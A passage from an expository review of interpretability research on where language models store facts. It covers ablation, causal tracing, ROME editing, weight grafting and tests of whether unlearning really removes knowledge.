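| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 83.55% | 8.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.60% | −0.14% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.40% | 10.82% |
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52% | 31.32% |

On these figures, feed-forward layers matter far more in every model, including Qwen.

In the knockout test, the researchers zeroed the attention or feed-forward output of five consecutive layers. They then measured enrichment much as Geva and colleagues had, but also counted tokens that were only close in meaning to words from the Wikipedia passages. Knocking out early attention greatly reduced enrichment in Qwen and the DeepSeek model. The researchers concluded that these models store a substantial part of their facts in early attention.

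The researchers trust the knockout test more because they think severing understates the importance of attention. When they sever one attention layer, the information can reach the same position through others, whereas a feed-forward layer's work at a position has no such alternative route. The evidence of self-repair makes this explanation plausible, and the restoration test also suggests that early attention matters in Qwen.

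However, the severing figure for attention is almost as low in Llama, which the paper groups with the models that store facts mainly in feed-forward layers. A low figure therefore can't show that a model has an important attention store with good alternative routes around it, because the figure would also be low if attention stored nothing.

A simpler explanation could also reconcile the tests. Many names span several tokens, and only attention can bring information about the earlier tokens into the vector at the last one. Knocking out early attention would leave the vector at the end of "Angela Merkel" without "Angela", so the feed-forward layers would look up an incomplete name. In the severing test, the researchers first restored the residual stream at that position, so it may already contain the complete name. Attention would then have little to add, but the feed-forward layers would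 still have to supply the facts.

All three results fit this account, in which Qwen depends heavily on early attention to assemble names and stores the facts elsewhere. They also fit storage in the attention weights, with the detours that the paper proposes. The researchers consider differences in how models split names into tokens a possible cause. Ryu and colleagues' comparison includes a Qwen model, but they searched only from layer 8 upwards, so it can't show which account is right.

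The differences between families aren't entirely consistent either. Knocking out early attention caused a clear drop in Llama 3.2 3B, unlike in the 1B model. Early attention also contributed in GPT-2 Large, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built from Qwen gave inconsistent results. The paper recommends that people editing facts in Qwen-type models target attention more than feed-forward layers. That advice depends on where the facts are stored, but none of the three tests changed any weights.

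### Transistors that only one game needs

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the logic of such experiments on a system people already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the type of processor used in early Atari consoles, and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started.

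Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and in a number of cases it stopped exactly one. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to conclude that the processor contains Donkey Kong transistors, since the transistors perform simple operations such as addition and aren't specific to any game. A game can be the only one to fail if, for example, no other game needs a certain operation while starting.

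On an Atari console, a game's instructions are stored in a memory chip inside the cartridge, not in the processor. A transistor in the processor can be necessary for Donkey Kong and irrelevant to Space Invaders even though the processor stores neither game.

The microprocessor analogy shows that selective damage isn't enough to establish that a component stores something, even when the experimenter can disable every part and measure the result perfectly. A language model isn't a microprocessor, though, and the analogy doesn't show that any particular claim about a model is wrong.

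### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long tried to draw stronger conclusions from selective damage by comparing patients with opposite deficits. Suppose one patient can no longer speak fluently but still understands speech, while another speaks fluently but no longer understands it. The second patient makes it unlikely that the first lost fluent speech simply because production is harder and suffers first from any injury. Researchers call this combination a double dissociation and usually take it as evidence that the two abilities depend on at least partly different mechanisms.

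In a language model, ablating component A might spoil answers about capitals but not currencies, while ablating component B does the reverse. This would rule out the possibility that answers to one kind of question are just easier to disrupt, but it wouldn't show that A stores capitals and B stores currencies.

A network could keep facts about capitals and currencies in one memory and send them to the output along two wires, one for each kind of fact. Cutting the first wire would remove every capital from the output and leave the currencies intact, and cutting the second would do the opposite. This is a perfect double dissociation, but neither wire stores anything, and both kinds of fact are still in the memory after either cut.

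Even if ablating a component impairs the recall of only one fact, that doesn't show the component stores the fact. If the network had a separate wire to carry each fact out of memory, cutting the wire for France's capital would spoil only that answer, and the memory would still hold "Paris".

### Disabling a memory that designers built in

It would help to know what ablation does to a component whose role is known in advance. Engram, a memory module from DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, comes close. Cheng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. The module works alongside the usual attention and expert layers:

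1. It takes the last two or three tokens of the text up to the current position.
2. A fixed hash function converts them into row numbers in large tables of trained vectors.
3. The module retrieves those rows. A learned gate uses the current residual stream to decide how much of them to let through.
4. It adds the result to the residual stream.

The hash function never changes, so the same short phrase always leads to the same rows. In an ordinary transformer, researchers have to discover or assume an addressing convention, but here the designers fixed it before training, as in a memory chip. The tables hold most of the module's parameters, and their role is to store whatever training associates with each phrase.

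Cheng and colleagues switched off only the module's output in a trained model. The model kept 29% to 44% of its original score on benchmarks of factual knowledge, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. It kept 81% to 93% on reading tasks, where the answer is in a supplied text. The researchers conclude that the module is the model's main store of factual knowledge.

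The ablation shows that the model relies on the module far more for facts than for reading. People who ablate ordinary models hope to find this pattern. Here the disabled component does contain a store, and that inference is safer than usual because the evidence for storage comes from the design.

Even so, the ablation doesn't show what the tables store. An entry for "Alexander the Great" might contain facts about him, or it might only identify the three words as one person's name, so that later layers can retrieve the facts from their own weights. Disabling the module would lower accuracy on factual questions in both cases. Cheng and colleagues suggest that with the module, early layers don't have to recognise common phrases. They also found that adding it improved some reasoning benchmarks at least as much as knowledge benchmarks, which wouldn't obviously happen if the tables only stored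 facts.

Ablation also removes the module's entire output at once, so the result doesn't distinguish the tables' contribution from the gate's. And since the model never ran without the module in training, part of the performance drop may come from unfamiliar input, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. A direct test would be to replace the table rows for one phrase and see whether a specific fact changes as intended.

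### What an ablation can establish

A carefully run ablation supports the claim that the model's score depends on a component's output, for the prompts and replacement value tested. This causal claim is stronger than the observation that the component's activity varies with the answer. It applies to the model as trained, when activations in later layers can change in response to the ablation.

If the effect of ablating a component survives several reasonable replacement values, including an optimal constant, it is less likely to be due to spoofing, where the replacement value misleads later components. If the effect is confined to one kind of prompt, the component isn't one that every answer needs equally, as the unembedding matrix is. Blocking attention between positions at particular layers can also show when information has to pass between those positions. Geva and colleagues used this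 method to find that information about the subject reaches the last position later than information about the relation.

A small effect can also support a firm conclusion. Suppose the model still names the capitals of many countries after an ablation, and neither the prompts nor the replacement value supplies them. The remaining components must then be able to produce those answers without the ablated component's information about the prompt, so the ablated component isn't the only store of those facts, although it may hold a copy. This is true even if other components compensate for the ablation (self-repair), because whatever they use to do so must be outside the ablated component.

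Ablation helps researchers choose which components to study. It can narrow hundreds of layers or heads to a few with little compute, and it can rule out the claim that a fact is stored only in a particular component. To find out whether a shortlisted component's weights store the fact, researchers have to change those weights and check whether the model's answer changes as intended.

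## Editing and transplanting weights as tests of storage

Experimenters can change a model's weights by calculating new values for them or by copying values from another model. Either way, they can choose the model's new answer in advance, which ablation doesn't allow. However, the change may produce the chosen answer even if the changed weights never stored the old one.

### Causal tracing

Before changing any weights, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used activation patching to decide where to change them. Their version, causal tracing, compares three runs of one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

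1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle" and the experimenter saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The noise is three times as large as the normal variation in embeddings, so the model loses track of the subject and usually answers wrongly.
3. In the restored run, the subject is still noisy, but the experimenter puts back one saved activation at one layer and token. The remaining layers then run as usual.

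Suppose the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.90 to 0.05, and restoring one vector raises it to 0.35. The total effect of the noise is 0.85, and the indirect effect of that vector is 0.30.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the prompt recovered part of this effect in the final layers, as expected so close to the answer. The new finding was that restoring it at the last token of the subject's name also worked in the middle layers, recovering up to 8.7 points at layer 15 of 48. Restoring only feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

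Meng and colleagues then restored a vector at the subject's last token while holding the feed-forward outputs there at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, but vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. This difference did not appear when they held the attention outputs instead. The feed-forward layers between the lowest and higher layers therefore turn the subject's vector into something the model needs for its answer.

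"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposed that middle feed-forward layers recall properties of the subject and that attention later copies these properties to the last token. It also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

Causal tracing does not change the weights, so a feed-forward layer would score highly even if it only turned "Space Needle" into an address for a later lookup.

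### Rank-one editing

To test their hypothesis on the weights, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, W, as an associative memory. The key is the list of neuron activations that W receives, and the value is the vector that W returns. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME works like this:

1. Find the key. Run the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Space Needle", and average the neuron activations at the last token. Call the result k′.
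2. Find the value. Search by gradient descent for a vector v′ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the building remains a tower. No weights change in this step.
3. Write the pair into the matrix:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ, where Λ = (v′ − Wk′) / ((C⁻¹k′)ᵀk′)

The vector v′ − Wk′ is the gap between the value the experimenter wants and the one the layer currently returns. C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, is the sum of kkᵀ over the layer's other keys. The new matrix returns exactly v′ for k′, and the factor C⁻¹ minimizes the disturbance to other stored pairs.

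The two-item memory from the discussion of storage shows how C⁻¹ keeps an edit to one key from changing what another key returns. The matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) returns (1, 0) for k₁ = (1, 0) and (0, 1) for k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). To make k₁ return (−1, 0) instead, we use C = k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ, which gives C⁻¹k₁ = (1, −0.75) and Λ = (−2, 0). The edited matrix has rows (−1, 0.75) and (0, 1.25). It returns (−1, 0) for k₁ and still returns (0, 1) for k₂. Without C⁻¹, the same edit would make k₂ return (−1.2, 1). A real layer has far more keys than dimensions, so an edit still changes what some other keys return.

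Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, a collection of false statements they wrote for the purpose. An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. For neighbouring subjects, which share the old answer, the old answer should remain more probable. The table gives three success rates for GPT-2 XL over 7,500 edits, each made separately, and their harmonic mean.

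| Method | Edited statement | Rephrasings | Neighbouring subjects | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% | 30.5 |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 89.2 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% | 66.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% | 35.6 |

After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. Meng and colleagues present ROME as a tool for studying one fact at a time. This may explain why it performed so badly when Garcia and colleagues used it to change 1,638 book-author pairs.

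### What a successful edit confirms

Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, and generalized best to rephrasings at layer 18, close to where the tracing effect had peaked. They took this as confirmation that the middle feed-forward layers store factual associations, and wrote that they seemed to understand both where and how the model stores them.

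The two experiments agree, which is some evidence about location, especially about which token matters. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalised poorly or affected other subjects, so a feed-forward layer at the subject's last token is a good place to control what the model says about the subject.

ROME's edits show that a layer can hold a new association, but they are much weaker evidence about where the model kept the original fact. The same is true of an edit that adds a capital to a copying head. The conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact makes this problem worse because, if it is true, edits should also succeed in layers that don't hold the fact in question.

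The layer comparison also relied on averages. Tracing effects and edit success can both peak in the middle layers on average even if, for an individual fact, the layer with the largest tracing effect is no better to edit than any other.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison separately for each fact. For each of 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J could complete correctly, they traced the feed-forward layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and recorded the largest effect at any token. They then edited the same fact with ROME at each of nine layers, starting from the original model each time.

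The tracing score and the edit score both have a maximum of 1. The tracing score is the share of the lost probability that the restoration brings back, which would be 0.30/0.85, or about 0.35, in the Space Needle example. The edit score is the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. If the new answer's probability starts at 0.02 and ends at 0.90, the edit score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

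If ROME worked by overwriting the old fact where the model stored it, and tracing found that place, the two scores should rise together. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict the edit score:

| Predictor | Variance in edit score explained |
| --- | --- |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
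| Tracing score | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once we know which layer they edited, the tracing score tells us almost nothing more about whether the edit worked.

We would discount these figures somewhat, because ROME's average edit score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and all the others. But the result also holds for success on rephrased prompts, which varied much more. There, the tracing score explained only 2.4 percentage points of the variance beyond what the layer explained.

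The result also held under many other changes, including using GPT-2 XL, using a second dataset, and looking only at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. When Hase and colleagues located facts by zeroing feed-forward outputs instead of restoring them, the correlations were again near zero, so this ablation was no better than tracing as a guide to editing.

They then changed the editing task to bring it closer to tracing. Besides inserting a false answer, they tried to:

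- bring back the answer the model gave when the subject was noisy
- make the true answer less probable
- make the true answer more probable
- make the model give the true answer even though the subject was noisy

The study ran each task with ROME, with MEMIT (a related method that spreads an edit over several layers), and with fine-tuning of one layer or five. Tracing helped most in the noisy-subject task, which most closely matches the tracing setup, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained. Using one good layer for every fact still worked better than choosing layers by tracing.

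### How an edit overrides content elsewhere

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply. This is possible because the residual stream is a sum. Suppose that layers 4 to 8 each add 1 in the direction of "Seattle" at the subject's last token, for a total of 5. An edit to layer 12 that adds 8 in the direction of "Paris" makes Paris stronger than Seattle, but layers 4 to 8 still add their 5 and their weights haven't changed. ROME searches for v′ with the rest of the model running, so it can find a vector that adds enough Paris to outweigh Seattle, or one that also subtracts Seattle. Overriding is also a problem for edits meant to delete knowledge, because the knowledge may remain in other layers' weights.

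An edit to layer 2 would have to work differently, since it acts before the layers that supply Seattle. It could add a strong enough signal for Paris to outweigh their output, or change their input so that they no longer look up the Space Needle.

Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", which is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture. Hase and colleagues also see a problem with this hypothesis, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, so it should matter where information enters. Both groups cite 2021 work by Zhao and colleagues on changing the order of layers. Meng and colleagues conclude from it that reordering does little harm, while Hase and colleagues conclude that arbitrary swaps do a great deal of harm.

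They conclude more broadly that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows where the model's activations carry information about a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. Neither quite identifies which weights hold the fact now. The lack of correlation could mean that tracing doesn't find where the fact is stored, that an edit doesn't need to be made there, or both, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

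The result refutes a rule for choosing where to edit a particular fact and removes the main support that ROME's success seemed to give to localization by tracing. It doesn't show that middle feed-forward layers hold no facts. Hase and colleagues still think tracing revealed the importance of the subject's last token. They used short prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, and they caution that larger models may differ.

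### The best possible edit at a random place

An edit's success depends partly on how well the experimenter designs it. If an edit works at location A and fails at location B, A may be special, or the method may have produced a poor edit for B. Wang and Veitch (2025) addressed this problem in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* by searching for the best edit at each location.

They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, using questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Li and colleagues had earlier trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones. They then selected the 16 heads whose classifiers did best and added a fixed vector to the output of each. The vector pointed from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. This made the model more truthful.

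Wang and Veitch first repeated that edit on 16 random sets of 16 heads. The edit worked much better on the selected heads, and on many of the random sets it had no noticeable effect. On its own, this result would be good reason to think that the selected heads were special.

They then replaced the fixed vector with an optimised edit. For a set of heads H in one layer, it changes the residual stream to

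new vector = old vector + (a·o) Σ Wₕbₕ, summed over the heads h in H

Here o is the list of outputs from all heads in the layer, and Wₕ is the part of the output matrix that belongs to head h. The strength of the edit for each input is set by a, and its direction is set by the vectors bₕ. Training adjusts a and bₕ until the model's preference for true answers over false ones has increased by a target margin. Setting bₕ to zero for all but the chosen heads restricts where the edit can write.

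For comparison, Wang and Veitch ran the same training with no restriction on heads. They call this aligning the full model, although it only adds one outer product to the attention output matrix in each layer. They measured how informative the model's answers were as well as how truthful, because a model that always declined to answer would never say anything false.

With optimised edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as full alignment. The same random sets that had looked useless often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 single heads chosen at random. Five matched full alignment, though none of the five had scored well with the classifier. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would match full alignment.

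These results show that producing a behaviour by editing a location doesn't prove that the behaviour is located there, even when the edit is small and works as well as any edit could. They also show that comparing the selected locations with random ones isn't enough if the editing method favours the selected ones. The classifier and the fixed vector came from the same activations, so heads where the classifier did badly probably also got a poor vector.

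Location still matters to some extent, since 19 of the 24 single heads failed to match full alignment. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch think these heads may have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it writes, though they don't consider their evidence rigorous.

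The single-head edit is also less local than its name suggests, because its strength, a·o, can depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, even though it writes through only one.

Truthfulness also differs from a single fact because one direction in the residual stream can make many answers more truthful, and many components can write in that direction. An edit that changes France's capital to Lima but leaves Japan's alone must respond to France in particular. ROME does this, so its precision is better evidence of storage than the success of a general edit. But ROME is also precise at layers where the causal trace is weak. Precision shows that the layer receives a usable key for the subject, and every layer that can identify the Space Needle may receive one.

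### Swapping weights token by token

Wang and Veitch's method and ROME both search for a change that gives the desired behaviour, and a capable search can succeed in places the model doesn't normally use. A transplant avoids this problem by using weights from ordinary training. Garcia and colleagues replaced a whole feed-forward layer this way in a very small transformer that they had built around its memory.

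Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to pretrained language models in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, titled *Dynamic Weight Grafting* in a later version. They fine-tuned a model on new facts, then copied some of the fine-tuned weights into the original model. The original doesn't know the facts, so any accuracy above chance must depend on the copied weights.

The experimenters swapped weights instead of patching activations because a patch also overwrites what earlier layers contributed. The residual stream at a token after layer 12 contains everything the first 12 layers added there. If an experimenter copies that vector from the fine-tuned model into the original and the right answer appears, layer 12 may have retrieved it, or layer 5 may have retrieved it and the later layers only passed it along. Copying the original model's vector into the fine-tuned one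 replaces the contributions of all 12 layers at once. Swapping the weights of layer 12 leaves the layer's input intact and changes only what the layer does with it.

Dynamic weight grafting lets the experimenter make such swaps separately for each component and each token:

1. Start with the original model and take the first token of the prompt.
2. Load the fine-tuned version of whichever components the plan lists for this token, such as the feed-forward layers in the upper half.
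3. Run the token through all layers, and save its attention keys and values.
4. Put the original weights back and go on to the next token.

Later tokens attend to the saved keys and values, so information that fine-tuned weights add at an actor's name can reach the end of the prompt even if the model uses only its original weights there.

### Enrichment and recall

Nief and colleagues used the models Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 1.1 2B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-2 XL. They invented 1,000 films, each with two real actors, a city, a genre, a release year and other details. They used ten templates to turn these into almost 10,000 training texts. Five of the templates were written like short articles, two were questions with answers, and three were single sentences. A typical test prompt was "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and an answer counted as correct if the first token of the co-star's name was among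 the model's five most probable next tokens.

They first swapped all weights at some tokens and none at the others:

| Tokens that use fine-tuned weights | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Actor's name and last token | close to the fully fine-tuned model in all four |
| Last token only | 53% in Gemma, much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| Actor's name only | 28% in GPT-2 XL |
| All except the name and last token | near zero in all four |
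| All except the name | better than the last token alone, except in Gemma |
| All except the last token | near zero, except in GPT-2 XL |

The fully fine-tuned Gemma model scored 100%. When only the name used fine-tuned weights, the new fact had to enter there, and the original weights at the last token could extract it. This is the enrichment that Geva and colleagues described. When only the last token used fine-tuned weights, the vectors at the name came from a model that had not been trained on the films, so the computation at the last token must have used the actor's identity to look up the co-star. Nief and colleagues call this second pathway recall.

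Grafting everything except the two pathways tests whether the model has another way to answer. In the example prompt, only "starred in a movie" would use fine-tuned weights. Accuracy was no better than in the original model, so the model needs fine-tuned weights in at least one of the other two positions, the name and the last token. The tokens in between can still matter. In Pythia and GPT-2 XL, using fine-tuned weights everywhere except the name worked much better than using them only at the last token. Nief and colleagues suspect that the model also looks up facts at the tokens in between, then collects them at the last token.

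The example prompt ends in "with", the word that introduces the co-star, so recall might have depended on that word rather than on the last position. Results were similar for the prompt "Q: Who starred in a movie alongside Brad Pitt? A: An actor named", which does not contain "with". The pattern also held for films with invented actors and for real films with shuffled casts.

### Which weights had to learn the facts

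Fine-tuning teaches a model both the form of the questions and the facts, so grafted weights can help for either reason. Nief and colleagues separated these effects by training a task model, which learned the form, and a relation model, which also learned the tested facts.

One comparison used the reversal curse. The task model was trained on each pair of actors in one order only, so it couldn't answer when the prompt began with the other actor. The relation model was trained on both orders. Nief and colleagues then copied weights from the relation model into the task model at the last token for Gemma and Llama, where recall was strong.

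Copying the attention output matrices and the feed-forward layers, while leaving the task model's query, key and value matrices unchanged, worked nearly as well as copying all the attention and feed-forward weights. Most of the benefit came from the last quarter of the layers. Copying the feed-forward layers without the output matrices reduced accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. Copying just one of the two matrices inside the feed-forward layers gave only part of the benefit.

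The task model in this comparison had already seen the same pairs of actors in the opposite order, so its attention weights may have contained some information about them. A second experiment ruled this out by using a task model trained on different actors and films. The hybrid in this experiment combined weights from three models, with the original model as the base. At the last token, in the upper half of the layers, the hybrid used the task model's query, key and value matrices and the relation model's output matrices and feed-forward layers. At the actor's name, it used only weights from the original and task models.

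The hybrid reached 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama with the task model's attention at the name. No weights at the name had learned anything about the films in the test, so in these cases the facts must have entered through the output matrices and feed-forward layers at the last token. Attention had only needed to learn the general task.

This result seems to conflict with attention knockout experiments. Geva and colleagues had found that disabling attention harmed the extraction of facts more than disabling feed-forward layers did. Nief and colleagues attribute the difference to how destructive knockout is. We think the two experiments also test different things. Knockout shows that the last token needs information from elsewhere in the prompt, and a hybrid would also fail if it had no access to the actor's name. Grafting shows which weights had to change for the model to learn a new fact,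 and these need not include the attention weights, even when the model needs attention to produce the answer.

The studies also used different models. Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 and GPT-J. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 XL had the strongest enrichment pathway and a weak recall pathway. The results for separate components come mainly from Gemma and Llama, so we wouldn't use them to correct an account of recall in GPT-2.

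### How far the grafting results reach

These models all had fewer than 3 billion parameters and learned the facts through fine-tuning. A fact that appears thousands of times in varied pre-training text may be stored in different places from one learned in ten passes through a few templates. When Nief and colleagues trained more gently and mixed in ordinary text, each pathway alone became weaker. They also fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, with five rewordings of each. The two positions together again nearly matched the fully fine-tuned model, but each alone did worse than with the invented films.

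Counting an answer as correct whenever it is among the model's top five tokens is lenient. Nief and colleagues print five random examples in which Gemma used fine-tuned weights only at the last token. Four of them count as correct, but the right name came first in only one. In another, the model gave "John" a probability of 90% and the correct "Uta" 0.8%, which was enough for fifth place. The transplanted weights supplied some information, since a name like "Uta" is unlikely to reach fifth place by chance. But a score of 53% by this measure doesn't mean the model would name the right co-star half the time.

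Nief and colleagues chose this measure because grafted models often favoured common words such as "the", or a different way of splitting the name into tokens. They suspect that mixing weights from two models makes the result less certain. A low score for one pathway may therefore reflect a poor fit between the two sets of weights as well as missing facts.

### New address or new content

In the toy network, rewiring the selector and rewriting the table gave the same four answers, so we can't tell from the answers which one was changed. The same ambiguity affects weight edits and transplants in real models.

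ROME partly resolves whether an edit changes content or an address, but only within the edited layer. It leaves the layer's first matrix alone, so the Space Needle produces the same key as before and only the value changes. If keys are treated as addresses and values as content, ROME edits content. But the new value, v′, then passes through all the later layers, and the search for it requires only that the model finally answers "Paris". The vector might represent Paris itself, or it might make the Space Needle resemble something that later layers already map to Paris. In the second case, the edit would change the address those layers use.

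Side effects can help to distinguish the two. Meng and colleagues added the penalty on "Space Needle is a" because an edit to one property can change what kind of thing the subject is. In one of their examples, an edit to an island's location led the model to treat the island as a university campus. An edit that also changes unrelated properties looks more like a change to the address used for lookup than a change to a stored fact. Hase and colleagues found that edits in later layers disturbed the subject's general description less than edits in earlier ones. We would expect this if the output of early layers helps to address later lookups, but later edits also have fewer layers left in which to cause damage.

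The grafts at the last token do not show what each matrix does. Nief and colleagues suggest that the attention output matrices trigger recall in the feed-forward layers, which would make these matrices part of the address. The attention output matrices could also write part of the co-star's name directly, as a head that maps France to Paris does. The feed-forward layers contain both keys and values. Since the graft needed both feed-forward matrices from the relation model, fine-tuning may have changed how the layer recognises an actor as well as what it returns.

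The choice of answers adds to the problem. Every co-star in the main dataset was a real actor, and the test scored only the first token of the name, such as "Jennifer". The original model could already produce all of these tokens. Fine-tuning could therefore have linked one actor to another by changing only addresses, without adding new content.

Testing a second relation would give better evidence, as it did in the toy network. The test prompts covered only the co-star, but the training texts also gave each film's city, genre and release year. An experimenter could train two relation models to give different answers for all of these details, then copy one matrix at a time from one model into the other. A matrix that changed only an actor's co-star would behave like stored content, while one that gave the actor every detail of another actor's film would behave like part of the address.

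## Removing stored knowledge and blocking access to it

Unlearning tries to remove an answer from a model, rather than give it a new one as editing does. If the model then stops giving the answer, training may have erased the association or only blocked access to it. Attempts to recover the answer should have different results in the two cases.

Suppose the toy network can no longer name any of its four capitals, and an experimenter retrains it on Japan, Kenya and Peru. If the bus was cut, the simplest repair is to reconnect it, which also brings back "Paris" for France, even though the retraining didn't include France. If the table was emptied, retraining fills the other three rows and leaves the row for France empty.

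The retraining facts must not reveal the fact under test. A network that still had a list of the four capitals, and had learned that no two countries share a capital, could infer "Paris" by elimination.

A blocked fact may also return when the experimenter rewords the question or changes the answer format, because the block may work only on the original form. A wrong answer alone is weak evidence that the fact was removed, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed to answer questions about biographies they had memorized.

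### Training a model not to answer

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 13 unlearning methods, divides them into two families. Inference-time methods intervene while the model runs, for example by corrupting the input or altering activations. They leave the weights unchanged, so the weights still store whatever they stored before. Weight-based methods train the model to do worse on the facts it should forget, or to say that it doesn't know. According to *K-Bench*, these methods assume that answers to a separate set of questions adequately show what knowledge remains.

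Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, treat unlearning as a kind of editing in which the new answer is a refusal. They compared five editing methods, including ROME, with four unlearning methods. After Llama 2 7B was edited with the method AlphaEdit, the word overlap between its answers and the right ones was 0.08 on 40 facts to forget and 0.69 on facts to keep, where 1 is the maximum. All their measures of forgetting depend on the model's output. A model that says "I don't know" when asked for the capital of France meets their objective even if its weights still link France to Paris.

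### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal more strictly. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning process. Removal is complete when

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Removing knowledge means that the weights after unlearning carry no information about the answer. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, and the training text had reflected that, the weights after unlearning should differ only by chance from those of a model trained on the real date. A model that always avoids the right answer still has the information, because when there are only two options, consistently choosing the wrong one reveals the right one.

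Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that can't be guessed from one another.
2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

The retraining in step 3 can undo a general tendency to withhold answers, but it can't teach the facts tested in step 4. Earlier tests measured how quickly a model relearned the forgotten facts themselves. Quick recovery in those tests was hard to interpret because the model might have been learning the facts from scratch.

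The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and four sets of multiple-choice questions: the years of twentieth-century events, a broad exam called MMLU, hazardous knowledge, and random birthdays of invented people. The model learned the facts in the first three sets during pre-training and the birthdays through fine-tuning. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions.

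The study tested three unlearning methods, each set to a strength that lowered accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Gradient difference raises the model's error on the facts it should forget while keeping error low on other text. RMU disturbs the model's activations on the unwanted topic. The third trains the model on wrong answers.

The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If these are 72% and 80%, the recovery rate is 90%. For facts from pre-training, the measured rate was at least 88% with every method. On the set of years, retraining still recovered much of the forgotten information even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%.

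For the birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so the rate doesn't drop to zero even when a fact is gone. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model knew almost all the birthdays, a recovery rate below 35% is about what we would expect from real removal. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes its effects easier to reverse. They warn that tests on fine-tuned facts, including many benchmarks that use invented facts, may make unlearning look more effective than it is.

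They also checked whether their method could detect facts they had deliberately hidden. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on birthdays until the model scored 98%. Then they froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. The weights that had learned the birthdays could not change, so unlearning could only block access to the birthdays. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays targeted for unlearning and was 82% on the others. Retraining on some of the targeted birthdays raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%.

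These experiments show that the information survived in the weights, but they locate it only in the model whose layers the researchers trained separately.

### Unlearning in the layers that look facts up

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of choosing which components to train, to test whether the choice of layers affects how well unlearning lasts.

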